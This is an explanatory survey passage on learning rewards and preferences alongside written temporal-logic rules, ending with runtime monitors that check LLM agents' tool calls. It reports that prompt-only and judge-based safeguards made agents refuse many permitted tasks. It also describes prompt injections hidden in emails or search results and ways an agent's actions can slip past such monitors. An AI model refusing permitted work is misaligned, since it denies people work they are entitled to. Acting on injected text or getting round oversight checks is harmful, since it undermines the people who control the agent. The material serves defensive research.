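*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, drops the assumption that the learner knows the labels. The solver infers the machine and works out which squares share a label at the same time. Because the number of histories grows very quickly, the program looks for pairs of histories on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagree, and checks how the agent acts after each history. On the patrol task, this reduced the number of stored pairs from 414 million to 292,000 and halved the computing time. In most trials it still recovered the rooms and the order of the patrol.

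Both methods start from the exact probabilities of an optimal agent's actions. Estimates from a limited number of runs nearly always differ slightly, so without a statistical test almost any two histories would seem to require different memory states. Shehab and colleagues report that such a test exists for the version with known labels but still has to be developed for the version without them. The journal version of the first paper, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), adds tests on a robotic arm and on real data from experiments with mice, the only living subjects in the experiments described in this section.

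## Written rules combined with learned preferences

The owner of a coffee robot can easily write a rule that it must never break a plant. Specifying how much delay to accept so that the robot stays farther from the plants is harder, but the owner can watch two runs and say which was better. Several designs therefore keep a written rule and learn the remaining preferences. They differ in whether the rule or the learned preferences prevail when the two conflict.

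### Learned weights inside a fixed formula

STL's robustness score measures by how much a run satisfies or violates a formula. Weighted STL multiplies each clause's score by a positive number before combining the clauses. For two clauses joined by "and", the score is

$$r=\min(w_1 r_1,\ w_2 r_2).$$

Let $r_1$ be the margin by which the robot gets within 1 metre of the office door, and $r_2$ the margin by which it stays more than 0.5 metres from the nearest plant. Run A gets close to the door but passes near a plant, run B stays further from both, and run C comes 0.1 metres too close to a plant:

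| Run | Door margin | Plant margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

B ranks above A with equal weights, but below A when the plant clause has a weight of 5. A larger weight makes a satisfied clause matter less here, because the other clause is then more likely to be the minimum. Run C ranks last with any positive weights, because its plant score is negative and multiplying by a positive weight can't change that.

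Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, use this property to adapt self-driving cars to their passengers. An engineer writes the traffic rules in STL, people compare simulated drives, and a program looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in as many pairs as possible. If someone prefers rolling through a stop sign to stopping, no weights can fit that answer, because a legal drive always scores higher than an illegal one. People's answers therefore affect only how legal drives rank against each other and how illegal drives rank against each other.

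Eight people each compared 50 pairs of drives at a stop sign and 50 at a pedestrian crossing. For each person and scenario, the program tried 1,000 random sets of weights on 35 of the pairs, then predicted the other 15. The competing methods were a Bradley-Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both received a summary of each drive's motion along with its ordinary robustness score. For one participant, the researchers also tested whether each method would choose a legal drive over one that broke the stop-sign rule:

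| Method | Stop sign: correct predictions | Crossing: correct predictions | Chose the legal drive | Chose the legal drive, after training on 50 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

Weighted STL predicted people's choices about as well as the alternatives, so the fixed formula did not reduce accuracy much here. Its 100% score on legal drives follows from the mathematics. The low scores of the other methods show what can happen when a preference model is trained without examples of violations, although 50 examples largely solved the problem. The participants saw only legal drives, so the study did not test how well the method works for people who want to break the rules.

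The guarantee also covers single runs but not their average. As with ordinary robustness, a policy that sometimes breaks the rule can still have the highest average score. If the robot's movements are partly random, the designer therefore has to enforce the unweighted formula separately, for example by requiring a minimum probability of satisfying it.

### Finding the best weights

Random sampling can miss the best weights, but exact optimisation is difficult because the weights along each branch of the formula multiply one another. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) take logarithms to turn the products into sums that a standard solver can handle. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the program first removes the parts of the formula whose score has the opposite sign to the total. Those parts cannot affect the result,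 whatever their weights.

In a first test, a simulated robot had to visit region A or B within 10 seconds, reach region C in the next 10, and keep out of an unsafe area. The program learned weights from five comparisons and planned the route with the highest score. Reversing one of the five answers changed the route, and reversing all five changed it again. The method therefore responds to small changes in the answers, but the test did not measure whether people would like the routes.

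The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula had five clauses about laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024. It then predicted the order of each pair of cars in 2025, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Cars and formula | Training: random sampling | Training: solver | 2025 race: random sampling | 2025 race: solver |
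|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only, full formula | 86.7% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| All cars, full formula | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% | 85.3% |
| All cars, no lap-time clause | 81.3% | 90.2% | 78.9% | 64.7% |

The solver always fitted the past races better than random sampling did, but it predicted the new race clearly better only once. Without the lap-time clause, it did much worse than random sampling because it had fitted peculiarities of the earlier races. The thresholds were also very loose, such as starting 20th or better, so the formula was more like a list of relevant measurements than a set of rules, and the weights mostly determined the ranking. Karagulle and colleagues say the main limitation is that an expert has to write the formula.

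### Which rankings the weights can reach

Fixing the formula also limits which preferences the weights can express. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with four runs and the score $\min(w_1x, w_2y)$:

| Run | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

Four runs have 24 possible rankings, but only the ratio of the two weights affects the order. As the ratio changes, the ranking moves from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2, 1, and each pair of runs changes places once. With six pairs, at most seven rankings are reachable. The paper lists seven, but these numbers give only six because two pairs change places at the same ratio. No ratio puts both lopsided runs, 1 and 4, above both more balanced ones. The program would therefore fail to learn that preference even from a person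 who answered every question consistently.

Writing the same rule twice, joined by "or", removes the limit. The formula "$\varphi$ or $\varphi$" permits the same runs as $\varphi$, but each copy has its own weights. The score is the larger of two minimums, so there are four weights, and the engineer can choose them so that each sets the score of a different run, which makes all 24 rankings possible. Joining the copies with "and" adds just as many weights but no new rankings, because the smallest of four weighted scores is still a minimum over $x$ and $y$.

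Rewriting a rule can therefore make more preferences learnable without changing what the rule permits. However, no rewriting allows a violating run to rank above a satisfying one. If two of the four runs satisfy the formula and two violate it, at most four of the 24 rankings are possible. Runs with a score of zero always tie.

This matters for rules like "come to a full stop". A speed cannot equal zero with a margin to spare, so every legal drive would score 0 and the weights could not rank one above another. The 2024 study avoided this by replacing the condition with a yes-or-no signal whose value is plus or minus infinity, so the other clauses determine the ranking of legal drives.

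For the robot task with regions A, B and C, Karagulle and colleagues proved that there is a set of 45 trajectories that the weights can rank in any order. Their test could not confirm that the weights can do the same for 12 trajectories the robot produced. This result is inconclusive because the test can miss cases where every ranking is possible. The researchers did not find it surprising, since several of the 12 trajectories were nearly identical.

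### An automaton that ranks trajectories

In weighted STL, people's answers adjust a written formula. In *RLAF*, an automaton's rankings replace people's answers as the training data for a reward model. The automaton's score for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\text{score}(\tau)=w_s N_s(\tau)-w_d\,d(\tau),$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in the right order and $d$ is the distance from the trajectory's last position to the next subgoal. The weight $w_s$ is much larger than $w_d$, so distance mainly separates runs that have completed the same number of subgoals.

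Suppose $w_s=100$ and $w_d=1$ in the coffee task. A robot that has fetched coffee and stops at (4, 5), one step from the office, scores $100-1=99$. A robot that stops in the office at (4, 4) without coffee is three steps from the coffee machine, so it scores −3 and loses the comparison. But the formula has no term for broken plants. A robot that fetches coffee and breaks a plant one step from the office would also score 99, beating a careful robot that is still three steps away. An engineer would have to add a penalty for entering the automaton's failure state.

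The reward model receives the environment state, the automaton state and the action, so it does not need a memory of its own. Its training loss for a preferred trajectory $\tau_p$ and a rejected one $\tau_n$ is

$$\max\big(0,\ m-(\hat R(\tau_p)-\hat R(\tau_n))\big),$$

where $\hat R$ is the learned return and $m$ is a chosen margin. With $m=1$, a lead of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a lead of 1 or more costs nothing. One version of the method trains the reward model once, on random behaviour. The other keeps collecting trajectories from the improving agent and retraining the model.

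A second scoring rule adds up values that an agent learned for each automaton transition in a simpler version of the task. In a dungeon game, partial runs with above-median scores under this rule led to success 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest. Agents in larger versions of the four grid worlds learned faster when they used these values.

The main tests, which used the first rule, covered four grid worlds, a car that collects items on hilly ground and a warehouse robot. The competing agents learned from handwritten rewards, reward machines or rewards based on an LTL formula. In two of the grid worlds, the version with retraining eventually earned the most reward per step. In the other two, both versions were competitive, and on the car and warehouse tasks both beat all the alternatives. But the automaton's score includes the distance to the next subgoal, which the reward-machine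 agents did not get. The advantage might come entirely from that extra guidance rather than from learning the reward.

### Why learn a reward from a known automaton?

An engineer who has the automaton could give a reward of 1 for reaching its accepting state and skip the reward model. *RLAF* argues that someone would still have to choose numerical rewards for subgoals, mistakes and delays, and that badly chosen numbers cause unintended behaviour. Ranking runs instead only requires deciding which one is better.

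This is a reasonable argument for tasks with many subgoals, where a single reward at the end gives the agent little guidance. It is weaker for a goal that a run either meets or fails, where any two reward values work as long as success earns more than failure. Reward shaping can also guide the agent before it reaches the final reward. The engineer still has to choose $w_s$, $w_d$ and $m$, even if their exact values matter less than those of rewards.

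The method comes with a proof that the agent's policy will be near-optimal under four assumptions:

1. A true return exists that agrees with every ranking, and the better run always leads by at least some fixed amount.
2. The reward model is able to represent the same order.
3. After enough comparisons, the learned return is close to the true return for most trajectories.
4. The agent tries every action in every state of the product infinitely often.

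The third assumption is the most important, and more comparisons do not guarantee that it holds. The learned return might have the right order but the wrong distances, as in the example of hot and cold coffee.

When the automaton and the reward model conflict, the agent learns from the reward model, because it never receives the automaton's output as a reward. As a result, a property that a model checker has proved about the automaton may not hold for the agent's learned behavior. The combination would make more sense if people also ranked runs that the automaton scores equally, such as deliveries with and without a spill, but the method deliberately uses no human feedback.

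### Rules that check each tool call

A written rule can also stay outside the learned part and block its actions. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, a system of this type for language-model agents. A developer writes rules with operators such as "before" and "after". For example, a rule might require that before the agent looks up an order, it has successfully called the tool that identifies the customer, and that the order belongs to that customer.

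Agent-C keeps a record of all tool calls and their results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to produce another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can return to an earlier point in the output and continue from there, but with models behind a commercial interface it has to prompt again.

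The tests used the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%. With it, both reached 100%, as expected from the method's soundness proof. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, a task counted as completed only if the agent had followed the rules, so some of this gain may come from the way completion was defined.

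In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write the rules in LTLf and compile them into automata, so each check only updates the automata's states. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, a guarantee might allow refunds only after approval and only up to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, their system, ContrAgent, blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent.

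They tested it with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on customer-service tasks from seven domains, some of which the written procedures allowed and some of which they prohibited:

| Method | Completed allowed tasks | Blocked prohibited tasks | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedures | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
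| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

Prompting and judging made the agent safer mostly by making it refuse too much. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18% of what it was allowed to do, while the agent with ContrAgent completed at least 77%. With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked 45% of prohibited tasks, but ContrAgent blocked 98%. Rules outside the model also remain in force after compaction, the summarising step that made the email agent lose its user's instruction.

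### What the rules leave to the agent

In both systems, the rule overrides the model on any call it forbids, but the model chooses among the remaining calls. In the healthcare tasks, the agent sometimes gave up after a blocked call when it could have tried again, and the success rate fell from 90% to 83%. In the university tasks, it sometimes made a permitted change to the wrong record.

Blocking also cannot make an agent do something. If a refund requires a later confirmation message, no single call breaks the rule, because the agent could still send the message. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send it. A rule that requires a particular tool call as the next action is easier to enforce, because ContrAgent can reject every other call.

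Some harm involves no forbidden call. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models that used instructions hidden in an email or a search result. Their contracts lowered the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, partly by using the benchmark's own list of legitimate recipients and other targets for each task. Of the attacks the contracts missed, 82% needed no malicious tool call, for instance because the agent only had to repeat something in its reply. The rest used calls whose arguments were legitimate values.

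A yes-or-no rule also doesn't measure how much a violation matters. When the researchers used contracts to grade recorded customer-service sessions, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's otherwise successful sessions broke a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Few customers would mind this as much as an unapproved refund, but both count as violations. A preference model could learn the difference from people's comparisons.

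### Recognising the events

Tool calls are much easier to detect than coffee machines, because the software receives the tool's exact name and arguments. But a rule only covers the events its author has linked to it. If an email agent can also run shell commands, it might delete messages without calling "delete email".

Many rules also depend on facts that the calls do not contain. Agent-C can require a refund to go to the original payment method, but only because a developer wrote a function that looks up that payment method in the database. Its guarantee assumes that such functions are correct and that no other program changes the data in the meantime. For the customer-service sessions, Xiao and colleagues left out the rules that need database facts and kept the 37 that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order.

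Events expressed in ordinary language are the hardest to recognise. ContrAgent's tests can check whether a user's message matches a text pattern, but a pattern that looks for "yes" would also accept "yes, I saw the list, but don't delete anything yet". For τ-bench, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool called "action_confirmed", which only records a confirmation. A rule can require this call before a refund, but the agent decides when to make it. If the agent misreads the customer's reply and records a confirmation, the refund satisfies the rule and goes through.
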